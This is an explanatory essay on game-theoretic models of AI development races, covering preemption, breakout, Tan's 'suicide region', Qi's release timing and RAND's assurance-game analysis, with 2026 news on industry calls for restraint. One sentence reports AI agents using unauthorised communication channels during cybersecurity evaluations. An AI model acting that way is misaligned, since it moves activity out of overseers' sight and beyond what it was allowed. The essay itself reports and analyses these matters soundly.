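# Preemption Races and Breakout in AI Development: When Being First Stops Paying and Whether Rivals Can Stop Together

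## What a preemption race is and what it means for a lead to invert

A preemption race is a contest over timing in which the first to move gains more than the second, so each side moves earlier than it would without a rival. Economists worked out the theory in the 1980s to explain why competing firms adopt a new technology sooner than is best for either of them. Nuclear strategists had already studied a harsher version, in which two countries that both prefer peace may each attack for fear that the other will attack first. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to advanced AI, where the rivals are companies or states and the move is deploying a system that might decide the contest.

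The system they have in mind is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use the term for AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter economically or militarily, and that is a big enough jump from existing AI to change the payoffs. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, defines superintelligence as a system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in every economically relevant domain. Either could start a preemption race, which needs only the belief that whoever deploys first gains much more than whoever comes second. A narrower system, such as one extremely good at breaking into computer networks, could also start one if enough people believed this about it. In the extreme case, the first to deploy gains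 a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

In a stand-down, all the main rivals in such a race halt or slow down, each on condition that the others keep to the agreement. Whether they can agree to one depends on what each expects from moving first, from moving second and from everyone waiting. Many disagreements about AI races are about how those three payoffs rank.

### A game of timing

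*Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) describes the simplest model, in which two identical firms each decide when to enter a market. Entry is irreversible, and the other firm sees it at once. After one firm enters, the other no longer has to anticipate its rival, so it picks the entry date that is best for itself. Both payoffs therefore depend only on when the leader enters. L(t) is what a firm gets by entering first at time t, and F(t) is what it gets if its rival enters first at t. Waiting allows the product to improve or become cheaper to make, but entering early brings profits sooner and for longer.

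The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a published model. Suppose a firm that goes first in year t earns 20t − t², which rises to a peak of 100 in year 10 and then falls. The follower earns 36 no matter when the leader goes. A firm whose rival could not go first would wait until year 10 and earn 100. But a rival that is free to move can enter a week before year 10, earn almost 100, and leave the patient firm with 36. The patient firm anticipates this and plans to enter two weeks before year 10, its rival plans for three, and so on. Each firm gains by undercutting the other as long as going first earns more than 36, which is true back to year 2, where 40 − 4 = 36. One firm therefore enters in year 2, eight years earlier than it would have liked, and both firms earn 36, which is 64 less than the leader would have earned in year 10.

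Economists call that lost 64 a dissipated rent, where a rent is the extra profit from being first. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed that with two firms, the threat of preemption equalises the rents of leader and follower, so it hardly matters to either firm which of them wins. Starting the race late does not preserve the rent either. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) shows that if two firms start where L already exceeds F, they risk moving at the same moment, and the expected loss from such a collision lowers each firm's expected payoff to F.

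Fudenberg and Tirole found that rent equalisation does not generally extend to races with more than two firms, and AI has more than two serious developers. The undercutting also requires that each firm can see the other's move and cannot commit itself beforehand. In the economist Jennifer Reinganum's earlier models, where firms in effect fix their dates at the start, identical firms adopt at different times because neither can react to the other.

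In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, late adoption by both firms is also an equilibrium if the gain from preemption is small enough. Let W be what each firm gets if both wait and adopt together in, say, year 15 of the example. If W is 110, neither firm has a reason to adopt first, because doing so yields at most 100. If W is only 80, a firm starts to gain from adopting first about five and a half years in. Both firms know this, so each tries to adopt before the other, and the first adoption moves back to year 2 as before, although each would have preferred 80 to 36. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015) shows more generally that preemption becomes inevitable when L exceeds anything a player could get in equilibrium by continuing to wait.

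Even with W at 110, the early race can still happen, because a firm that expects its rival to jump from year 2 onwards cannot do better than to jump in year 2 itself. The early race and the long wait are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone. Smirnov and Wait report that Fudenberg and Tirole considered the better equilibrium a natural focal point, the outcome each firm would expect the other to expect. That seems reasonable for two phone makers, who will have another product to launch next year, but it is a weaker assumption for two states that may get only one try.

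When F is above L, each firm would rather the other went first, because the second firm into a market may be able to launch a better phone at a lower cost. Both can end up waiting longer than a lone firm would. Economists call this waiting game a war of attrition. In the first two years of the example, L is still below 36, so neither firm is keen to lead. Whether F is above L can also depend on how late it is. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) models a case in which a player benefits for a while from its rival having moved but incurs a penalty for being last, so players have reason to delay until that penalty starts to matter.

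### Surprise attack and the two basic games

The firms above know each other's payoffs and have no reason to doubt each other's sanity. Without that confidence, a race can start between two sides that both want to avoid one. The economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of an armed householder who comes downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but either may do so because he thinks the other is about to, and the other may be about to shoot only because he has the same fear.

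Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether rational calculation, as opposed to panic, could produce this spiral between two nuclear powers. The paper became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In a later edition of the book, Schelling (1980) starts from payoffs like these, with A's payoff first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
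| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by holding back too and 0.5 by attacking. If B attacks, A loses 0.5 by holding back and gets 0 by attacking. Each side does best by matching the other, so there are two Nash equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both attack. This is an assurance game, which other writers call a stag hunt, a coordination game or a trust dilemma. Both sides prefer peace, and they can have it if each is confident enough that the other will hold back.

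How confident A must be depends on how much a surprise attack would gain. Let P be the chance that the other side attacks without good reason, whether through madness, accident or a secret taste for war. Let h be the value of a successful surprise, which is 0.5 in the table; the victim loses h. Leaving aside A's own chance of a slip, holding back is worth (1 − P) − Ph and attacking is worth (1 − P)h, so holding back is better as long as P is below 1 − h. With h at 0.5, that limit is 0.5. At P = 0.2, holding back is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. At P = 0.8, holding back is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1, so even a perfectly peaceable A attacks. The limit falls as h approaches 1, the value of peace. If h were 0.9, holding back would no longer be better once P reached 0.1.

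Once h goes above 1 it is a different game. With h at 1.5, again an illustrative figure:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −1.5, 1.5 |
| **A attacks** | 1.5, −1.5 | 0, 0 |

Now each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The only Nash equilibrium is mutual attack, which gives each side 0, when mutual restraint would have given each 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because if A were certain that B would hold back, A would have even more reason to attack. To avoid mutual attack, the players need an enforceable agreement or different payoffs. Abraham and colleagues treat the AGI race as one of these two games, depending on how the shared risk of hurrying compares with the reward for being first.

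Schelling suggested changing the payoffs by making surprise less reliable. If an attack achieves surprise only with probability Q, its expected value is Qh. With h at 1.5 and Q at 0.6, that is 0.9, which is below 1 and so restores the assurance game, though only if the chance of an irrational rival is no more than 10 per cent. A country may therefore benefit from visibly reducing its own capacity for surprise, or from paying for its enemy's alarm system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

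Schelling found that the spiral of "he thinks we think he thinks" does not arise between two calculating players who both know P for each side. If P is over the limit for at least one side, both attack. If it is under the limit for both, the chance of an attack stays at its original small value. A longer standoff can raise the risk, however. If each side has repeated opportunities to attack and a small independent chance of doing so irrationally at each one, those chances accumulate. At 5 per cent a turn, the cumulative chance passes one half on the fourteenth turn (a calculation from Schelling's formula, not his own example), so a player who faces that many turns should attack straight away.

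The spiral does appear when fear changes behavior by degrees rather than through a yes-or-no decision. Nervous people become more likely to attack as their fear grows. The spiral also appears when a calm government relies on an imperfect warning system. Any such system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will accept more false alarms. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to adjust its own alarms. Both would gain from less sensitive systems, but neither can easily check the other's settings, because much of what matters is a rule for interpreting ambiguous evidence, which inspectors cannot count.

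This version probably applies best to AI. Schelling's reassuring result requires both sides to know P, and no AI developer knows the chance that a rival will deploy recklessly. A company or ministry that has decided how much evidence of a rival's progress would make it deploy has in effect built a warning system, and the rival cannot see how much evidence would set it off.

### Where "breakout" comes from

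Breakout is a sudden dash, open or secret, from restraint or a shared pace to a decisive capability. The term comes from arms control, where it has a legal and a technical meaning. *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (Henderson, 2021) defines the legal meaning as breaking out of commitments under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and the technical meaning as reaching a nuclear weapons capability before diplomacy or force can prevent it.

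Cold War planners worried about breakout from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to build nationwide missile defences. According to the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, the treaty also banned the development and testing of mobile and space-based systems because these could provide the base for a nationwide defence. In the 1980s, supporters of President Reagan's missile-defence research programme defended it as a hedge in case the Soviet Union deployed alone. The Heritage Foundation's *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* urged preparations for rapid procurement in case Moscow broke out or seemed about to. But work that prepares a country to respond to a breakout also prepares it to break out itself.

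Breakout is even more of a worry for plans to abolish nuclear weapons. The Global Security Institute's *Glossary* describes it as a violation by an aggressor that would then impose its will on the world as the sole nuclear power, and lists the fear of it among the main obstacles to abolition. This is the nuclear use of the word closest to what people fear from AI.

Breakout time is how long a side would need to reach the capability after deciding to dash for it. For nuclear weapons, the usual measure is the time needed to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives the International Atomic Energy Agency's conventional quantity for highly enriched uranium as 25 kilograms. It also warns against reading too much into breakout estimates, because every country has a breakout time,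 the material is not yet a weapon, and the estimate measures what a country could do, not what it intends. Breakouts are rare. When the nuclear age was almost seventy years old, the Council for a Livable World counted one country, North Korea, that had broken out to build a bomb.

AI has no agreed threshold like the 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium used to estimate nuclear breakout time. This makes AI breakout time harder to estimate, and a rival may badly overestimate or underestimate it. That uncertainty increases breakout instability, the danger that one side will deploy an unready system first because it believes its rival is near the threshold.

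### What "the lead inverts" can mean

People who say that the leader's advantage inverts may have any of three situations in mind, and they lead to quite different predictions.

The follower's payoff, F, may be higher than the leader's, L, perhaps because the first developer pays for the research and suffers the accidents while the follower copies what worked. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among the limitations of their model and accept that it would change each country's strategy. If F is higher, each side waits voluntarily, so nobody needs a treaty to prevent a rush to deploy, and news that a rival is close to deploying is no cause for alarm. The risk is that both sides delay too long. The argument fails if the winner can shut everyone else out, because the follower then gains nothing by waiting.

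A different claim is that going first is worth less than everyone waiting, but still more than going second. This ranking (W, then L, then F) gives an assurance game. Both sides want restraint to hold, and it can, but it depends on what each believes about the other, and a false rumour might be enough to end it. A catastrophe that would strike both sides can create this situation. Suppose it takes 50 off both L and F in the example, whichever firm goes first, and leaves W at 80. The most a leader can get is now 50, so waiting becomes an equilibrium. But L and F still meet in year 2, at −14 each, and a firm that expects its rival to jump then still has no better reply than to jump as well. Inspections and hotlines can help here in a way they cannot when F is above L. If L is also above W, nothing has inverted, and the sides are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

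Finally, the lead may be so long that the leader loses little by stopping. The lead has not strictly inverted here either, because going first still has the highest payoff and the leader still expects to go first, but it has no need to hurry. If the rival in the example could not enter before year 8, the leader could wait until just before then and collect almost 96, compared with 36 when the two are level. The predicted outcome is that the leader pauses alone, without an agreement or any trust, for no longer than its lead lasts. The laggard has a strong incentive to use the pause to catch up, preferably in secret, and a leader that believes it is six years ahead may be only one year ahead.

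## The view that rivals will race even towards expected ruin

On the bleakest view of the race, the prospect of an AI catastrophe that would hurt every country gives none of them a reason to hold back. Two close rivals will each try to deploy first, even if both expect to end up worse off than they are now, because each expects coming second to be worse still.

### Why breakout might defeat a treaty

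Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expressed an early version of this view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that an arms control treaty on superintelligence was unlikely to last if the race was close, because breakout would be too easy.

The argument starts from how decisive a short lead might be. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to compress a century of military research into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. If progress were fast enough, a lead of a few months might be sufficient.

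Enemies have kept arms treaties before, but Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would be less stable because a cheat could gain much more. The agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. A side that secretly built more would have gained very little, because the other could still have destroyed it. Cheating would have been worthwhile if arsenals had been close to zero, which is why plans for nuclear abolition raise worries about breakout. Aschenbrenner adds that limits are fragile when the technology is changing quickly, as with the naval limits agreed after the First World War. An AI treaty would be fragile too, since a secret programme that got a few months ahead might gain a decisive advantage.

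Aschenbrenner also doubts that the relevant governments would ever be willing to sign an agreement, because a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see how much it could gain by winning, and so will be tempted to cheat. He would rather the United States and its allies built a long lead and used part of it to work on safety.

Some later evidence fits this. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out several agreements that rival governments might reach. According to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press story in The Times of Israel, the easiest was a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release was harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself was harder still. The harder agreements are roughly those that a government would gain more by breaking.

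The argument also needs both governments to believe that the winner takes nearly everything. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, collect evidence that many in Washington believe this. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. But the three authors, who oppose racing, do not think China is yet set on reaching superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner did not think so in 2024 either, though he expected that to change.

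Aschenbrenner takes seriously the risk that people lose control of superintelligent systems, which would be a disaster for the winner as well. The argument so far lacks a reason why either side would leave the treaty despite this shared danger.

### Tan's two payoffs

David Tan, who works on finance at the American University of the Middle East and Macquarie University, answers with a model. He first released it as *The Suicide Region* in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

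Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up their work on AGI when its outcome is so uncertain. In finance, a firm that can invest either now or later usually does better to wait if the outcome is very uncertain, because it may learn before spending anything that the project will fail. Even rivals in a winner-takes-all patent race may both hold off. Tan's explanation is that waiting protects a firm from its own mistakes, but a country that waits would still suffer if its rival's mistake caused a global catastrophe.

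In the model, two sides compete and the game ends when one of them deploys. The leader's and follower's payoffs are:

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

- V is the value of a working AGI.
- S is the share of that value that goes to the side that comes second. Tan expects it to be close to zero.
- π is the probability that the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend.
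- D is what a catastrophe costs each side.
- I is what the leader spends on deploying, which it cannot get back.

Only the leader incurs I. With probability π the system is safe, and the two sides split its value in the proportions 1 − S and S. With probability 1 − π it is unsafe, and each side loses D, including the one that did nothing.

A side that expects its rival to deploy compares L with F. The catastrophe term, −(1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

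L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Catastrophe could be ten or a thousand times worse without changing which of the two payoffs is higher.

Tan lists as a limitation the assumption that a catastrophe would harm both sides equally, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Each side compares its own L with its own F, and both include its own D, so D cancels even for a country that would suffer twice as much as its rival. The cancellation does depend on the chance of catastrophe being the same whoever deploys, and on the rival deploying if this side does not.

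### Three thresholds

Setting L equal to F and solving for V gives the preemption threshold, the value of the prize above which going first beats going second. Setting L equal to zero gives the survival threshold, above which going first has a positive expected payoff. Tan adds a third threshold for an imaginary social planner who cares equally about both sides. The planner deploys only if the sum of L and F, πV − 2(1 − π)D − I, is positive.

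The example in the last column uses illustrative figures (π = 0.8, I = 10, D = 200 and S = 0) that are not Tan's.

| Threshold | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | I / ((1 − 2S)π) | 12.5 |
| Survival | (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π) | 62.5 |
| Social planner | (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π | 112.5 |

Each side's expected loss from catastrophe is 0.2 × 200, or 40. The preemption threshold leaves out this loss, the survival threshold includes it once, and the planner counts it twice because both sides bear it. A planner who also cared about the rest of the world would wait for an even bigger prize.

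Tan calls the range of prize values between 12.5 and 62.5 the suicide region, where a side deploys at an expected loss for fear of coming second. If the prize is worth 40, the leader expects 32 from it, minus 40 for the catastrophe and 10 for the cost of deploying, which comes to −18. The follower expects −40, so a side does 22 better by going first, even though it still expects a loss.

If D rises from 200 to 2,000, the leader expects −378 and the follower −400. The difference is still 22 and the preemption threshold stays at 12.5, but the survival threshold rises to 512.5, which makes the suicide region ten times as wide. The worse catastrophe makes racing a worse choice without making either rival more cautious.

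Tan wrote for the Lowy Institute that nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but a state might do so if it saw the alternative as certain defeat. With π at 0.5 and the other figures unchanged, the suicide region runs from 20 to 220.

Two of the paper's formal statements contain slips, though neither affects the main result. Proposition 3 defines the size of the suicide region as the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold, and states that it grows with D. The subtraction should be reversed, because the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold grows with D, by 0.25 for each extra unit in the example.

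Proposition 2 gives a condition for the suicide region to exist, but the printed condition contains V, which is in neither threshold. The correct condition, for S below a half, is D > SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). If the winner takes everything, the bound is zero, so any shared catastrophe creates a suicide region. If the follower gets a fifth of the prize, D has to be above about 17 in the example.

More safety research would narrow the region. Tan assumes that π rises with research time τ as π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning, so progress is quick at first and then slows. If λ were 0.2 a year, π would reach 0.8 after about 8 years and 0.95 after about 15. The region would then run only from 10.5 to 21. But if one side waited the extra seven years, its rival could go first in that time.

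The model does not predict when anyone will deploy. Tan has V move randomly over time, as is usual in finance models, but the thresholds depend only on payoffs at the moment of deployment, so V's growth rate and volatility don't affect them. Tan places today's race inside the suicide region without estimating V, D or π from data. The model shows that sane governments could end up there, but nobody has yet measured whether they have.

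### Why nuclear deterrence is different

A nuclear war would also have been a shared catastrophe, and neither superpower started one. Tan attributes this to each side's credible second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to destroy the attacker. Neither could gain by attacking, so a country that held back could expect peace.

Tan therefore sets F at roughly zero in the nuclear case. D then appears only in the attacker's payoff, so it no longer cancels out. If π is the chance that a first strike destroys the other side's weapons before they can be used, attacking pays only when the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With the same figures as before, this threshold is 62.5. It rises with D and as the second strike becomes more secure. If a first strike had a 10 per cent chance of working, the prize would have to be worth more than 1,900.

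In Tan's AI race, a rival that falls behind cannot retaliate with a second strike. If the leader's system is safe, the leader dominates the rival. If the system is unsafe, the rival suffers whether or not it held back.

Hunter Ash, who rejects most of the case for AI safety, made a similar argument in 2026. Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons and never fire them, whereas people who fear AGI think that building it is the same act as firing it. If so, a country can show restraint only by not having AGI at all, which leaves it no way to retaliate if its rival has been building AGI in secret. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post that quotes Ash at length, replies that a high enough risk of catastrophe makes joint restraint stable.

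The nuclear threshold of 62.5 is the same as the survival threshold in the AI example, so Tan's contrast comes from what a side gets if it holds back, which is peace in the nuclear calculation and a rival with AGI in the AI one. Tan's result is about the second situation, and it doesn't show what two sides would do if each thought the other might wait.

### The side that thinks it is safer

So far, both sides have agreed on π. Suppose instead that one of them thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. D no longer cancels, but it now pushes that side to go faster. With S at zero, the gain from going first is:

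L − F = π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The last term, which Tan calls the saviour premium, is the harm a side expects to prevent by deploying before a more careless rival can.

If D is 200 and a side puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, the premium is 20. That is more than the deployment cost of 10, so the preemption threshold falls from 12.5 to −12.5. This side would rather go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it (V = 0), because it expects −50 from leading and −60 from following.

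A side needs to believe it is only slightly safer than its rival to get this result. In the example, a believed advantage of 5 percentage points is enough to justify deploying. If D is 2,000, half a point is enough. The people who worry most about catastrophe therefore need the smallest believed advantage to justify hurrying. Both sides can believe that they are the more careful one, although at most one of them is right.

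Tan connects this to what Nick Bostrom and colleagues called the unilateralist's curse. When several people could each take a risky step alone, whoever is most optimistic about it tends to take it, so it happens too often. Tan finds the saviour's reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google.

The premium can also be negative. A side that put its own chance at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.9 would have a premium of −20 and a threshold of 37.5, so fear of catastrophe would hold it back somewhat. Company leaders do not often say that a competitor's chance is better than their own.

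### Two firms and a release date

Companies can pressure each other to hurry even if none of them expects to rule the world. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms that start development at the same time and choose when to release. Qi mentions two episodes that suggest the problem is real. In December 2025 Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI after a Google model overtook ChatGPT on important tests. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

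In Qi's main example, the first firm to release gets 70 per cent of the market and the second gets 30 per cent. A model's quality after t periods of development is 1 − e^(−t), so it rises quickly and then levels off towards 1. The firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a period. A firm with no rival would release after 2.40 periods, when quality is 0.91. With a rival, the first release comes after 0.38 periods, when quality is 0.32. At that point leading and following are worth the same, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model.

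Qi measures harm to the public by the square of the shortfall in quality, which makes the harm more than fifty times greater at 0.38 than at 2.40. A planner who took this harm into account would wait until 2.64, only slightly later than a monopolist that ignores the public, so almost nine-tenths of the haste comes from having a rival. This result relies heavily on Qi's assumption that a better model is safer. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but much less so for a system that is dangerous because it is very capable.

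Qi's model works differently from Tan's. In Tan's model each side suffers from the catastrophe but the harm cancels out, whereas in Qi's the public bears the harm and the firms don't count it. Neither firm in Qi's model deploys at a loss, so there is no suicide region, but the product still comes out much too early.

More competitors make the race worse in Qi's model, because the followers split the same 30 per cent, so coming second is worth less. By Qi's formula, a third firm would bring the first release forward from 0.38 to about 0.17.

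The payoffs in Qi's model do not support the conclusion that both firms release at 0.38. If they released together, they would split the market and earn about 0.15 each, but a firm that let its rival go first and then released a much better product at 2.40 would earn 0.21. One firm should therefore release early and the other late. Qi treats a cluster of releases by xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2025 as striking confirmation that rivals release together, but in the corrected model the releases are far apart.

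A similar problem affects the result Qi considers most striking, that a compulsory waiting period makes AI less safe. Qi imagines a regulator that freezes a model once the firm submits it and allows its release some time later. Qi argues that firms would submit earlier to make up for the delay, and so release a worse model. But the delay postpones the leader's and the follower's profits equally, so it cancels out of the comparison between them. The firms would still submit at 0.38, and the public would get the same model a little later.

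### Warning shots

Many people expect a limited AI disaster, something like Chernobyl, to frighten the rivals into cooperating. Tan's examples include a trading system that sets off a global financial crash and a grid-management system that cuts off power to hospitals.

Tan doubts that such a warning shot would slow the race. It would raise each side's estimate of D, but D has no effect on the preemption threshold. If a side thinks itself safer than its rival, a higher D also increases the saviour premium, so the disaster could speed up the race. A warning shot might also lower estimates of π, but this would not help much. A fall in π from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the preemption threshold only from 12.5 to 20, while the survival threshold rises from 62.5 to 220.

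Tan makes one exception, for a disaster bad enough that governments change the payoffs, either by holding whoever deploys liable or by dividing up the prize. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they don't change the payoffs.

Events in 2026 partly tested this view. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had used unauthorised communication channels during cybersecurity evaluations, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down when safeguards cannot keep pace, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In 2023 Amodei had not thought slowing down made much sense, but he said current systems now provided far more evidence of how AI can fail. These incidents were small compared with Chernobyl, but they helped change the minds of people who lead the competing companies.

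The competition remained even after minds had changed. The Associated Press listed domestic rivals, China, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations also thought competing incentives could make such a slowdown unlikely.

People inside the companies describe the same trap. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI describing a "deadly race" that no single participant was willing to leave. Gao and the signatories also call for coordination, which suggests that, unlike Ash,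 they think there is a way out.

By the end of November, the companies were asking for rules that would bind all of them. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reports that Amodei wants the government to be able to block training runs and releases, because only a law would ensure that everyone complied. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

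This looks like the start of Tan's exception, although the request is still far from becoming law. It does not show whether Tan is right about the payoffs, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would want a law that stopped everyone, and so would a company in an assurance game that was willing to stop but did not trust the others to.

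## The view that mutual restraint serves each side's own interest

Tan's calculation assumes that if one side holds back, the other will deploy. Several other writers consider the case where the rival might hold back too. They argue that if racing is dangerous enough, even a purely selfish government would prefer that nobody raced, and would keep to an agreement as long as it expected its rival to do the same. The race would then be an assurance game, and the rivals could stop without anyone forcing them.

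*A Theory of International AI Coordination*, a 2018 essay, argued that the payoffs determine which game the rivals are playing. Babic and Wong (2026) compared the competition between the United States and China to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. In their comparison, the stag is partly trade and partly avoiding mistakes, such as a spiral that begins when one country overestimates the threat from the other.

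### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, built a simple model. Two countries each choose a normal pace of development or an accelerated one that neglects safety. They choose once, without seeing each other's choice. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, representing the harm a rushed AGI might do to everyone.

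Restraint in this model means keeping to the normal pace. Nobody stops, and AGI arrives anyway.

The table gives one country's expected payoff for two values of c. The values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3 are illustrative and do not come from RAND.

| Who accelerates | Expected payoff | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 56 |
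| Only the rival | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 24 |
| Both | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 40 |

If the rival keeps to the normal pace, this country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, here 0.7, by accelerating. Being first is worth A − B more than being second, so the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 0.2 × 80 = 16. Accelerating also subtracts c from this gain, so the country ends up 6 better off if c is 10 and 4 worse off if c is 20.

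If the rival is accelerating, this country bears c whether or not it accelerates too, so c does not affect its choice, just as D did not in Tan's model. Accelerating raises its chance of being first from 30 to 50 per cent, which is again worth 16. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will therefore accelerate too, however large c is.

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when c is below (0.5 − x)(A − B) and in an assurance game when it is above. With c at 10, they are in the dilemma, and each ends up with 50 instead of the 60 it could have had. Making acceleration less useful can move them into an assurance game, just as making it more dangerous can. If the slower country won 40 per cent of the time, the gain from accelerating would fall to 8, and a c of 10 would be enough for that.

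The same payoffs show how much a country must trust its rival for restraint to be worthwhile. With the original figures, a country that holds back gains c − 16 if its rival does too and loses 16 if the rival doesn't. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is at least 16/c. This threshold is 80 per cent when c is 20, but only 10 per cent when c is 160.

A close race can make restraint more or less attractive. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, the closer two countries are, the more sense it makes for both to call off the race. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought a close race would make a treaty collapse. In the model, a close race gives each country only an even chance of winning the prize, so racing is worth less than a confident leader might think. But if the countries are so close that a small sprint would decide the winner, x is low and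 both are strongly tempted to sprint.

Abraham and colleagues assume that two countries racing is no more dangerous than one country racing alone, and they accept that dropping this assumption would change the game. If the second racer added more than 16 to the harm, each country would do better by holding back even if its rival raced, so neither would need to trust the other.

### When AGI could arrive in any round

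Governments can change course while AGI is still years away, so Abraham and colleagues also study a game with many rounds. Repetition can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, each cheats in the last round because the other can no longer respond. Both foresee this and so cheat in the round before as well, and so on back to the start. Nobody knows in which round AGI will arrive, which helps cooperation, but that round also decides who gets the prize.

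In the repeated model, p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. While they wait, the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets C per round if both hold back, and a country that races alone gets F, which has nothing to do with the follower's payoff of the same name. In the simplest version each country picks a pace at the start and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Joint restraint is then a Nash equilibrium if:

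((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

This example uses the earlier figures with c at 10 and assumes that C − F is 2. A country that races alone gains 6 when AGI arrives but gives up 2 in every round before that. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the country can expect nine rounds before it arrives, so it gives up 18 to gain 6. At 25 per cent it can expect three, and the loss equals the gain. At 50 per cent it can expect only one, so it gives up 2 to gain 6. Restraint therefore lasts only while the chance of arrival is under 25 per cent a round.

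If that chance rises as the technology improves, an agreement that suited both countries at first will stop suiting them as AGI gets close. Governments that foresaw the agreement failing might well leave it earlier. The model keeps p fixed, and a changing p is left to future work.

This result depends on C being larger than F, meaning that a lone racer earns less in the meantime than it would by holding back. That could be true if haste causes accidents or diverts money from useful products. AI companies appear to believe the reverse, since customers go to whoever has the best model. Suppose racing alone brings in 2 more per round than holding back, instead of 2 less. Restraint is then impossible with c at 10, and with c at 20 it is possible only if the chance of arrival is above a third. Below that, the profits from racing outweigh a danger that is still far off. With c at 20, restraint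 therefore gets easier as AGI approaches.

Countries can also base their choices on what has happened so far. Under a strategy called grim trigger, each country holds back until the other accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. A country that cheats gets a head start of one round. If AGI does not arrive in that round, the race is level again and both countries face c.

If the interim returns are the same whatever anyone does and the cost c is 10, two countries that could not react to each other would both race, because the gain of 16 is larger than the cost. The threat of retaliation under grim trigger changes this, because a country that cheats gets the 16 only if AGI arrives during its head start. Restraint then holds if (1 − p) × 16 is less than 10, which means that the chance of arrival, 1 − p, must be below 62.5 per cent a round.

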